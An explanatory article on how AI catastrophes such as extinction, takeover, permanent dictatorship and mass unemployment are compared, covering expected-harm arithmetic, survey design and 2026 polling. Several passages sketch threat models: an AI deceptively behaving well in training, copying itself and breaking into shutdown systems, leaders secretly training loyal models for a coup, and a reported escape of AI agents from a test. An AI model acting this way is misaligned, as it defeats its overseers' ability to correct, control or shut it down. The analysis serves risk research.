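# How people rank AI catastrophes against one another, and why the ranking matters

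## The outcomes being compared and what it means to rank them

People who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could harm humanity on a very large scale fear different outcomes. Some fear that AI will kill everyone. Others fear a dictator whom nobody can ever remove, an economy with no work for most people, or a gradual loss of human control over the world. Governments, companies and charities have limited money and attention for these dangers, so in practice they rank them, whether or not they write the ranking down. Ranking them well requires judging separately how probable each outcome is and how bad it would be. People often conflate these two judgements, and the overlapping names of several outcomes make this easier to do.

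### The outcomes

Extinction means the death of every human being. Ryan Greenblatt sketches one route to it in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. AI systems that already hold all effective power expand their industry until they boil the oceans or strip the living world for materials, and people die as a by-product. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, and that humans live in widely scattered and very different places. Anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the last survivors.

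A near-extinction catastrophe kills most people but leaves enough survivors for humanity to recover. The standard example is an engineered disease. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a synthetic pathogen could do far worse, since its makers could design it to spread faster, resist treatment and lie dormant for longer. Without heavy preparation, such as stockpiles of protective suits, they think a single release could kill most people on Earth.

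Permanent dictatorship is rule by one person or a small group that nobody can end from within or outlast. No regime has achieved it so far. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2005, observed that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asked whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or whether the world was lucky. He thought the answer depended largely on succession, because a dictatorship has to survive the death of the dictator. AI might help it do so by providing a workforce that would not grow old or become disloyal. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a ruler could replace soldiers, police and officials with machines that obey completely, keep a stored copy of a perfectly loyal model, and restock the whole workforce from it.

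In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes. For example, a system might behave well during training because it expects good behaviour to bring it power later. By the time its developers discover the deception, it has copied itself many times and broken into the systems they built to shut it down.

In a human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to gain decisive control over everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how company leaders might do this. In its scenario, they secretly train their models to be loyal to them, and the models pass this loyalty on to later generations. The armed forces buy these later models, which the leaders then use to stage a coup. An ordinary coup needs many soldiers to help or at least not intervene, whereas this one might need almost nobody. A human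 takeover need not become a permanent dictatorship, since the new rulers could fall out with one another or lose power later.

Mass unemployment means that AI does so much of the work that a large share of the people who want jobs cannot find them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a scenario in which automation hits whole sectors at once, so clerks, translators and programmers, for example, might all lose their jobs within a couple of years and have no related occupation to move into. They would lose their income and, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes, an important source of purpose.

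Loss of human agency means that people in general lose real influence over their economy, culture and government, suddenly or by degrees. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a version in which firms hand management to AI because competitors that do so move faster. Each decision saves time or money and looks sensible, but people end up with an economy they cannot follow, let alone direct. When this happens through many small steps and without a takeover, it is called gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder and a harsher form. In the milder form, relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy and may even grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing. In the harsher form, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many humans struggle to meet basic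 needs, even though the economy is booming.

### How they overlap

The broadest term, existential catastrophe, covers several of these outcomes. It means extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The precipice* (2020), sorts such events into extinction, permanent collapse of civilisation, and permanent dystopia. The term excludes a near-extinction catastrophe by definition, because humanity recovers, but it could include a permanent dictatorship over a large and healthy population. This is why Sienicki and Sienicki reject the number of deaths as a measure of how severe an existential catastrophe is. They also insist that permanence needs its own evidence, because showing that people had lost control for decades would not show that they could never get it back.

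A person's estimate for "existential catastrophe" should never be lower than their estimate for extinction over the same period, because existential catastrophe includes extinction. People also can't simply add the likelihoods of overlapping outcomes to get a total.

The outcomes can also cause one another. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but very damaging case in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. 80,000 Hours describes a similar fictional scenario. In 2029 an American company builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Out of fear of China, the government puts all domestic AI development under one secret council, on which the company holds three of nine seats. By 2032 unemployment is rising, AI companies supply most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds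 of millions of AI workers. When the president proposes blocking a merger between the two biggest AI firms, the council's economic models forecast disaster and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives' AI systems draft most of the council's proposals and filter most of the news the public sees, so the executives could seize power openly but don't need to.

This one story includes job losses, a general loss of agency, and control by a handful of people. Anyone ranking mass unemployment against the other outcomes has to decide whether to count only the lost jobs or also what they might lead to.

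Takeover and extinction are just as easy to confuse. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems did take over, there would be about a 25% chance of extinction, and that, averaged across the possibilities, about half of the people then alive would die. He calls this guess speculative and low-effort. The 25% combines roughly 15% from industrial expansion, 4% from AI systems that actively want to kill people and 5% from the violence of the takeover itself. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die. These figures also depend on his definition of "death", which includes some changes that people never agreed to, such as rewiring someone's brain so thoroughly that a very different person results.

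John Clark Levin disagrees with the shape of this estimate. He expects humans to fight back, so he thinks a takeover would probably end either with relatively few deaths or with extinction. An average can hide this difference. An expected death toll of half of humanity could mean that half of all people are certain to die, or that there is a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that nobody does, and only the second case involves a risk of extinction.

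### Likelihood, severity, concern and priority

Likelihood is how probable a person thinks an outcome is. Caplan (Econlib, 2008), for example, put 5% on a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting a thousand years or more. The time span matters as much as the percentage, so his 5% is a very different claim from somebody else's 5% for extinction this century.

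Severity is how bad a person thinks an outcome would be if it happened. It has no natural unit, so people who want to put numbers on it have to choose reference points. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the difference in value between immediate, painless extinction and the best future humanity could build, and they call a development a "grand challenge" if decisions about it shift expected value by at least a thousandth of that difference. Most people have no such scale and compare outcomes directly. The severity ratio for two outcomes is how bad a person thinks one is divided by how bad they think the other is. Someone who thinks extinction is thirty times as bad as mass unemployment has a severity ratio of 30 for that pair.

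Concern is how worried a person says they are. It depends on how likely and how severe they think an outcome is, but also on how soon they expect it and how much it would affect them personally. A translator who expects to lose her job next year may worry about unemployment every day and rarely about extinction, even though she agrees that extinction would be much worse. Her honest answer to a poll about worries would reveal little about how likely or how severe she thinks each outcome is.

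Priority is how much a person thinks should be spent or given up to prevent an outcome. It depends on both the danger and what can be done about it. 80,000 Hours judges problems by their scale, how few people already work on them, and how solvable they look. It ranks extreme concentration of power through AI among the world's most pressing problems. Yet for now it advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

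### The arithmetic of a ranking

The usual way to combine the first two judgements is to multiply them:

**expected harm = likelihood × severity**

The European Union's AI Act uses a looser version of the same idea. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't specify how to combine them (European Commission, *Article 3*).

In an example with invented numbers, someone assigns mass unemployment a likelihood of 40% and a severity of 1, and extinction a likelihood of 2% and a severity of 30. The expected harm of unemployment is 0.40 × 1 = 0.4, and that of extinction is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, so extinction ranks higher even though it is twenty times less likely. If the person instead gave extinction a severity of 10, its expected harm would be 0.2 and unemployment would rank higher.

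| Severity of extinction (unemployment = 1) | Expected harm of unemployment | Expected harm of extinction | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Extinction |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Unemployment |

The tipping point is a severity ratio of 20, which is the larger likelihood divided by the smaller. The likelihoods are the same in every row.

Overlap between outcomes can also change the ranking. The example counts only the harm of unemployment itself. Suppose that one case of mass unemployment in twenty led to a permanent dictatorship, and that this person gave dictatorship a severity of 30 too. That would add 0.40 × 0.05 × 30 = 0.6 to the expected harm of unemployment, for a total of 1.0, and unemployment would move ahead of extinction mostly because it might lead to dictatorship. Listing permanent dictatorship separately in the same ranking would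 then count some of that harm twice.

Expected harm still does not settle where to spend money. For that, the relevant quantity is what a particular measure achieves:

**value of a measure = (reduction in likelihood × severity) ÷ cost**

Suppose a government can spend a billion dollars on either a jobs programme or a safety programme, and extinction keeps its original severity of 30. The jobs programme would cut the likelihood of mass unemployment from 40% to 36%, reducing expected harm by 0.04 × 1 = 0.04. The safety programme would cut the likelihood of extinction from 2% to 1.9%, reducing expected harm by 0.001 × 30 = 0.03. The jobs programme therefore prevents more harm, although extinction has the larger expected harm. If the safety programme cost half as much, it would prevent more harm per dollar. The formula doesn't cover measures that make an outcome less severe but no less likely,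 such as generous unemployment pay. Their benefit is the likelihood of the outcome multiplied by the reduction in its severity.

Both formulas require a person to put very different harms on one scale and multiply severity by probability. Some people reject the multiplication and would give up more than the formulas justify to rule out the worst case, however improbable it is. Even people who accept the formulas and agree on every probability can rank the outcomes differently, because the formulas don't specify how severe each outcome is.

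Some real disagreements have this form. The last premise of Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is that permanently disempowering nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith grants is open to question. He notes that Ord's definition counts new kinds of moral agents as part of "humanity", so someone who expected AI successors to build a good future could accept all of Carlsmith's probabilities and still reject the conclusion. Greenblatt writes that raising the chance of extinction after a takeover from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't change what people do, because the survivors would be powerless and the future much worse either way. That increase would matter enormously to someone who cares above all about whether people now alive survive.

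In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson thinks human takeover is plausibly worse than AI takeover, because he expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. He allows that heavier training for economic output could make AI systems less nice. A reader who thought both takeovers equally likely but trusted human rulers more than machines would rank them the other way around.

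## How survey questions turn judgements into a ranking

Few people have a likelihood and a severity in mind for each AI catastrophe, so researchers have to build a ranking from simpler answers. The kind of answer they ask for can change which outcome ranks first.

### Rating each outcome separately

In the simplest format, respondents rate how concerned they are about each outcome on a list. Researchers then rank the outcomes by the share of people who chose the highest one or two levels of concern. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

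These answers measure concern, which can reflect how bad respondents think a scenario would be, how likely they think it is, or both. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show which. Respondents can also rate one scenario highly without rating any other lower. Even the scenario that worried the researchers least got one of the top two ratings from more than 30% of them.

### Picking a few from a list

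Researchers can make respondents more selective by asking only for their top concerns. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. The ranking orders the risks by the share of experts who picked each one. This still measures concern, but only about each expert's top three risks, so a risk that every expert ranked fourth would have scored zero.

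The same panel rated how severe the harm from each risk was likely to be, and this produced a different order. Overreliance on AI was eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. The change of format may not explain the whole gap, because the experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but picked top concerns from the full list.

The order also depends on how finely the researchers divide the list. More experts picked weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern than any other item (26.8%). "Disinformation and influence" got 22.1%, and "loss of consensus reality", a closely related risk, got 21.6%. If these two had been a single item, between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts would have picked it, depending on how many chose both, and it might well have come first.

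Answers come closer to measuring priority when the list covers every political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

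Some researchers give respondents no list of risks and sort their written answers into categories afterwards. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes that this stops people from choosing risks they had never heard of. In surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents brought up AI unprompted. Open questions show what is already on people's minds, which can be very different from the beliefs they report when asked directly. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of AI researchers named a threat to human existence as their greatest worry. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked directly, between 41% and 51% of the researchers they surveyed put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. Both results can be true, because a researcher who sees a 10%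 chance of extinction may still worry more about something nearer.

### Rating likelihood and impact apart

Asking about likelihood and impact separately removes the ambiguity of "concern", which merges the two judgements into one answer. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 scenarios on both. Both groups rated existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, as much less likely than economic or ethical ones (a regression coefficient of −1.489) but higher in impact (0.958).

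Researchers can rank catastrophes by multiplying each one's likelihood and impact ratings, as in the formula for expected harm. But points on a rating scale are not probabilities or amounts of harm. Suppose that on scales from 1 to 5 someone gives mass unemployment a 4 for likelihood and a 3 for impact, and gives extinction a 1 and a 5. The products are 12 and 5, so unemployment ranks higher. Yet this person might think unemployment is 40% likely and extinction is 2% likely but a hundred times as bad, in which case extinction has five times the expected harm. The impact scale can't record that opinion, because its highest score is only five times its lowest.

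### Choosing between two outcomes

In a forced choice, respondents see two outcomes and say which is worse. Their answers measure severity if they are told to assume that each outcome happens, and priority if they are asked which outcome society should prevent first.

Forced choice and ratings can produce opposite orders from the same people, as in this invented group of ten:

| Number of people | Very concerned about jobs | Very concerned about extinction | Single worst outcome |
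|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Extinction |
| 1 | No | Yes | Extinction |
| 4 | Yes | No | Job losses |

Jobs come first in the ratings, by nine to six, but extinction comes first in the forced choice, by six to four. Nobody has contradicted themselves. Five people are very concerned about both outcomes, so they add equally to both totals in the ratings, and only the forced choice shows which they think is worse. A newspaper could accurately report either that more people worry about jobs than about extinction or that most people think extinction is worse.

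Forced choice doesn't measure strength of feeling, so six people who think extinction slightly worse than mass unemployment will outvote four who think unemployment far worse.

With three or more outcomes, a group may have no consistent ranking at all. Suppose a population consists of three blocs of equal size:

| Bloc | Worst | Second worst | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Extinction | Dictatorship | Unemployment |
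| B | Dictatorship | Unemployment | Extinction |
| C | Unemployment | Extinction | Dictatorship |

Blocs A and C think extinction is worse than dictatorship, which makes a two-to-one majority. Blocs A and B think dictatorship is worse than unemployment, by the same margin. Extinction should therefore rank as worse than unemployment, but B and C form a two-to-one majority for the opposite view. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's is circular. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

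A pollster who compared only two pairs could make any of the three outcomes rank as the worst by choosing which pair to compare first. If the pollster first compares extinction with dictatorship, then compares whichever is judged worse with unemployment, unemployment ranks as the worst. Starting with dictatorship and unemployment makes extinction rank as the worst, and starting with unemployment and extinction makes dictatorship rank as the worst.

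The cycle persists even if the blocs are unequal, as long as each contains less than half of the population. If A has 40% of the people, B 35% and C 25%, extinction gets the most first places, and 65% of people rank it above dictatorship. Yet dictatorship has the average rank closest to first (1.90, against 1.95 for extinction and 2.15 for unemployment), so a report based on average ranks would put it first.

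### Best-worst scaling

Comparing every pair takes many questions, since 18 outcomes make 153 pairs. Best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff, gets much of the same information from fewer questions. Respondents see a small set of items, often four, pick the top and bottom ones, and then do the same with other sets. For example, someone sees extinction, AI takeover, permanent dictatorship and mass unemployment, and picks extinction as the worst and unemployment as the least bad. That answer settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of takeover and dictatorship unknown.

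*The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017), a study of the emotional tone of phrases, describes the usual way to score items, which is to take the percentage of times people chose an item as the top one and subtract the percentage of times they chose it as the bottom one. Scores run from −1 to 1. An outcome that people picked as the worst 60% of the time and as the least bad 10% of the time would score 0.5.

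*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compared best-worst scaling with ordinary ratings by having people judge how positive or negative language was. With the same total number of judgements, best-worst scaling gave significantly more reliable results, most clearly when each item had about five judgements or fewer. Words are more familiar than AI catastrophes, so the size of the advantage may not carry over. Forcing a choice should still help, because people can't give every catastrophe the top rating.

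The question determines what the method measures. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used it to identify which messages about AI people found most compelling, not which outcome they thought was worst.

The scores are also only relative. A population that worried about none of the outcomes would still produce a ranking. Orme (2018), in *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*, written for the survey-software company Sawtooth Software, recommends an "anchored" version for researchers who need to know whether an item passes a threshold of importance. The scores don't show how many times worse people think one outcome is than another. If everybody always picks extinction as the worst, it scores 1 whether they think it twice as bad as the alternatives or a million times as bad. If the three equal blocs above chose from all three outcomes, every outcome would score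 zero, so the cycle would look like indifference.

### Paying money or accepting a risk

Researchers can also ask how much a respondent would pay to make each outcome less likely, and rank the outcomes by the amounts. This measures priority, and a government can compare the amounts with costs. But the amounts also depend on income, and nobody can pay more than they have. Someone who would give up everything to prevent either extinction or a permanent dictatorship gives the same answer for both, even if they think one is much worse.

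Economists sometimes calculate willingness to pay from a model instead. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an imaginary planner who acts for everyone's benefit would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction. Because that figure follows from assumptions about how much people value consumption and how they weigh the present against the future, it is not evidence of what real people would pay.

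A question about accepting one risk to remove another comes closest to measuring a severity ratio. Suppose a woman could remove a 10% chance of permanent dictatorship by accepting some chance of extinction, and the most she would accept is 2%. If she judges by expected harm, the two risks are equally bad for her at that point:

**0.02 × severity of extinction = 0.10 × severity of dictatorship**

Her severity ratio is therefore 5. The calculation fails for people who reject multiplying probability by severity, and a person who would accept no chance of extinction has no finite ratio. It also requires respondents to grasp the difference between probabilities such as 2% and 0.2%.

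### Questions that bundle outcomes

All these formats assume that respondents are judging the same outcome. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. A researcher who gives extinction a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment 9% will answer 10%, and so will one who gives extinction 9% and disempowerment 1%. The answers therefore can't help anyone rank extinction against permanent dictatorship or AI takeover. Grace and colleagues discuss the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", so readers can easily forget that the question also covered disempowerment.

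A short label can also bundle more than one risk. Saeri and colleagues' "power centralization" covers both the concentration of power in certain groups and an unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who picks it might fear a dictator or a very rich monopoly.

Polls about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement bundle a different pair of judgements, whether AI risk deserves action and how it compares with other threats. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Some who disagreed objected that AI was not as serious a threat as war or pandemics. They might still have supported action on AI if the statement had left out the comparison.

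### Number formats, question order and unfamiliar scenarios

The format of a probability question can change the answer enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 2% for AI causing human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of other probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answer as "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

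A change that large would alter almost any ranking. In the earlier example, extinction outranked mass unemployment once it was rated more than 20 times as severe. If the likelihood of extinction were 1 in 30 million instead of 2%, it would have to be rated more than 12 million times as severe.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone trying to express the same feeling of risk might therefore choose a somewhat lower probability in the 1-in-X format. This seems unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000, and the examples of very rare events probably caused most of the difference. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' expertise might protect them from such effects, but they did not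 test this with examples of their own.

Question order may matter too. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. The researchers asked about occupations had first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off, but Grace and colleagues could not tell whether this or some other difference in the questions caused the gap. A poll that asked about several jobs before asking about mass unemployment could affect its answers in the same way.

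Vivid detail can make an outcome seem more likely. One version of Grace and colleagues' extinction question specified that the cause was humans' "inability to control" advanced AI. That is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Different people answered the two versions, so no one gave inconsistent answers, but naming a cause may have brought a concrete story to mind.

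People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Most people know somebody who has lost a job, but Trippenbach and colleagues point out that nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Respondents who first come across gradual disempowerment in a survey have to judge it from the researchers' one- or two-sentence description.

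## What the public says it fears most

Most Americans say they worry that AI will take jobs, disrupt politics or threaten human survival. When pollsters let them compare these fears, the ones closer to daily life usually rank above extinction. Nearly all the questions measure concern, and a few measure likelihood or priority, but none compares the severity of different outcomes. The polls therefore can't show whether people think extinction would be worse than a permanent dictatorship or mass unemployment.

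### Human survival

Several 2026 polls asked Americans about AI and human survival, and the share who saw a danger ranged from 27% to 73%. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September. In it, 38% were "very" concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% had little or no concern.

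On 13–15 September, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults for the news outlet Politico about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Despite the second title, the answers are closer to estimates of likelihood than to measures of fear, and the labels are vague. One person might call a 5% chance of everyone dying "significant", while another might reserve the word for a 50% chance. "Almost certain" could mean that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or only that such an outcome is almost certainly possible.

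Earlier polls produced lower figures. In a YouGov poll of 2,177 adult US citizens, conducted between 18 February and 1 March, 41% were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race on Earth. In Jain's poll of registered voters, which ran from 29 May to 3 June, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely.

| Poll | Date (2026) | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
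| YouGov | February–March | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain | May–June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | Mid-September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Late September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

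There was plenty of alarming news in September, but that alone doesn't show that fear of extinction soared. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) mentions OpenAI's statement that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company, and a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic over the threat to humanity.

But the polls differed in wording as well as date. YouGov counted respondents as concerned only if they worried that a technology *will* end the human race. Quinnipiac counted anyone who worried that AI *could potentially threaten* human survival, which also covers near-extinction and dangers that humanity escapes. Quinnipiac also repeated a question from March about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed. People could have become more afraid of extinction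 without changing their minds about daily life, but the different wordings probably explain much of the gap.

### Harms rated one at a time

YouGov used the same scale for many other harms, so they can be compared with extinction. Misinformation worried the most people (84%), followed by threats to personal privacy (83%), effects on children's development (79%), government surveillance (76%), radicalisation (75%) and political polarisation (74%). Far fewer (41%) worried about the end of the human race. But YouGov asked about technology in general, so some people who worried about surveillance may have had cameras or phones in mind, and some who worried about the end of humanity may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

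Polls about AI alone show a narrower spread. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. They put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% in various polls. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll they also cite, 77% of Americans worried that people would use AI to stir up political chaos and 71% that AI would permanently put too many people out of work.

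Of these figures, the 71% comes closest to measuring concern about mass unemployment. Questions about the number of jobs instead measure what people think is likely. Gallup (2026) found in a survey with Bentley University that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs. Only 6% expected it to create more over the next decade, according to Semafor. "Fewer jobs" could mean a slightly weaker labour market or an economy with no work for most people, so the 79% can't all count as predicting a catastrophe.

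An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC came closer to measuring people's priorities. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 US adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the workforce. Roughly half rated promoting innovation this highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. On this evidence, control and jobs tie for first place, though respondents did not have to choose between them.

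Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was job losses, including his own. He could picture driverless trucks running on the motorway all day and night. A poll that asked for his greatest worry would record only jobs, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everybody. He said he didn't know where AI would lead and couldn't do anything to control it.

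Gradual disempowerment rarely appears by name in polls, but people raise parts of it themselves. When the polling firm Change Research invited written answers, many respondents worried about deepfakes and disinformation. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* describes another recurring worry, that people would depend on AI and lose the ability to think for themselves. One young man foresaw "a more dependent, less problem solving society". In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the survey's co-author Katherine Ognyanova says people are concerned about AI making important decisions without human supervision. Both fears are about gradually losing influence, but respondents could hold either one without imagining that the loss would be permanent or affect all of humanity.

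### Choosing between fears

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two threats concerned them more, and 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and the rest had no opinion.

This doesn't mean that most Americans fear a human takeover more than an AI takeover, since humans can use AI to harm humanity without seizing power, through fraud, cyberattacks or engineered diseases. The 33% also doesn't mean that few people worry about autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days before Quinnipiac's results, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Many of them presumably worry even more about what other people will do with AI.

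Many Americans suspect AI companies of seeking power. In a CBS News (2026) poll on 13–15 May 2026, 78% of adults said the companies were encouraging people to use AI because the companies wanted more power for themselves. The same share said they wanted to replace human workers, and 68% said they wanted to make tasks easier for people. People can suspect a company's motives without expecting it to stage a coup. None of these questions mentioned permanent dictatorship, and concern about surveillance or damage to democracy is only a rough measure of how much people fear one.

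The options in a poll can also push a major fear down the ranking. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll about data centres in which people named their biggest concern. Higher electricity costs came first with 29%, followed by blackouts with 24% and job losses with 21%. Majorities were concerned about jobs in the ratings, but in this poll people had just been thinking about data centres in their own area, and two of the options concerned the power supply.

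Jobs rank first again under best-worst scaling, at least for messages about AI. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who found those about jobs the most compelling and those about existential risk the least.

### AI among other problems

People consider AI much less important when they compare it with other public problems. Respondents in the five-country survey ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This had not changed much a year later, at least in the United States, where only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their top two issues. But that poll ended on 3 June, so it doesn't capture any effect of the warnings and incidents that followed.

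AI looks far more prominent in another 2026 survey. Each year Chapman University in California asks Americans how afraid they are of a long list of things, and in spring 2026 AI made the top ten for the first time. According to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI "hurting the economy" came seventh. AI replacing humans at work and AI harming personal relationships were both in the top 25, just behind climate change. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, points out that fear of AI also outranked the fear of a loved one dying or becoming seriously ill.

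Chapman University ranks fears by the share of people who are afraid or very afraid, so a fear can enter the top ten because others fall, even if no more people have become afraid of it. Madata.GR's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στους δέκα μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών για πρώτη φορά* (2026), an article on a Greek news site, reports that 51.9% worried about AI's effects. That would have narrowly missed the top ten a year earlier, when the tenth-ranked fear was at 52.7% in Chapman's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025). New questions may also have helped AI enter the top ten. AI replacing people in the workforce was already on the 2025 list, at 49.2%, and people may already have feared for politics and the economy before Chapman asked about AI's effect on them.

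Jain's and Chapman's results are compatible, because a voter can be very afraid of what AI will do to elections and still want the government to deal with prices first. The two surveys also describe the problem differently. Somebody who fears that AI will wreck the economy may choose "the economy" from a list of issues, and the pollster will not count that as concern about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people see AI as one of several forces making life less secure, rather than as a separate problem. If so, the 6% understates how much people want done about AI's effects, though probably not how much they want done about extinction.

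### Evidence from outside the United States

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) asked people in Sweden what they expected from AI rather than what they feared. The survey went to a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 completed it. They said whether AI "will" or "will not" lead to each listed development and, if they thought it would, when.

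| Development | Expected it at some point | Expected it within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Very large increase in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 9.5% |

The shares of Swedes who expected mass unemployment, damage to democracy or uncontrollable AI at some point were fairly close. But Swedes were about three times as likely to expect mass unemployment or damage to democracy within ten years as to expect uncontrollable AI in that time. Someone who cares mainly about the near future could therefore rank loss of control last without thinking it much less likely in the long run.

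The Swedish answers also suggest that people disagree more about whether AI is dangerous than about which danger is greatest. Fors Connolly and colleagues statistically sorted respondents into groups with similar answers. In one group, with 42% of respondents, about 70% expected mass unemployment, 69% expected damage to democracy and 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. In the largest group, with 47% of respondents, the order was the same, but the figures were 21%, 14% and 11%.

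It is hard to know how much thought respondents gave these predictions. Only 28.4% expected machines that could do every job as well as humans, while a larger share expected superintelligent machines that humans could not control. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could escape human control without being able to do every job, such as cutting hair. But many people may have been responding to a familiar image from films rather than making a forecast.

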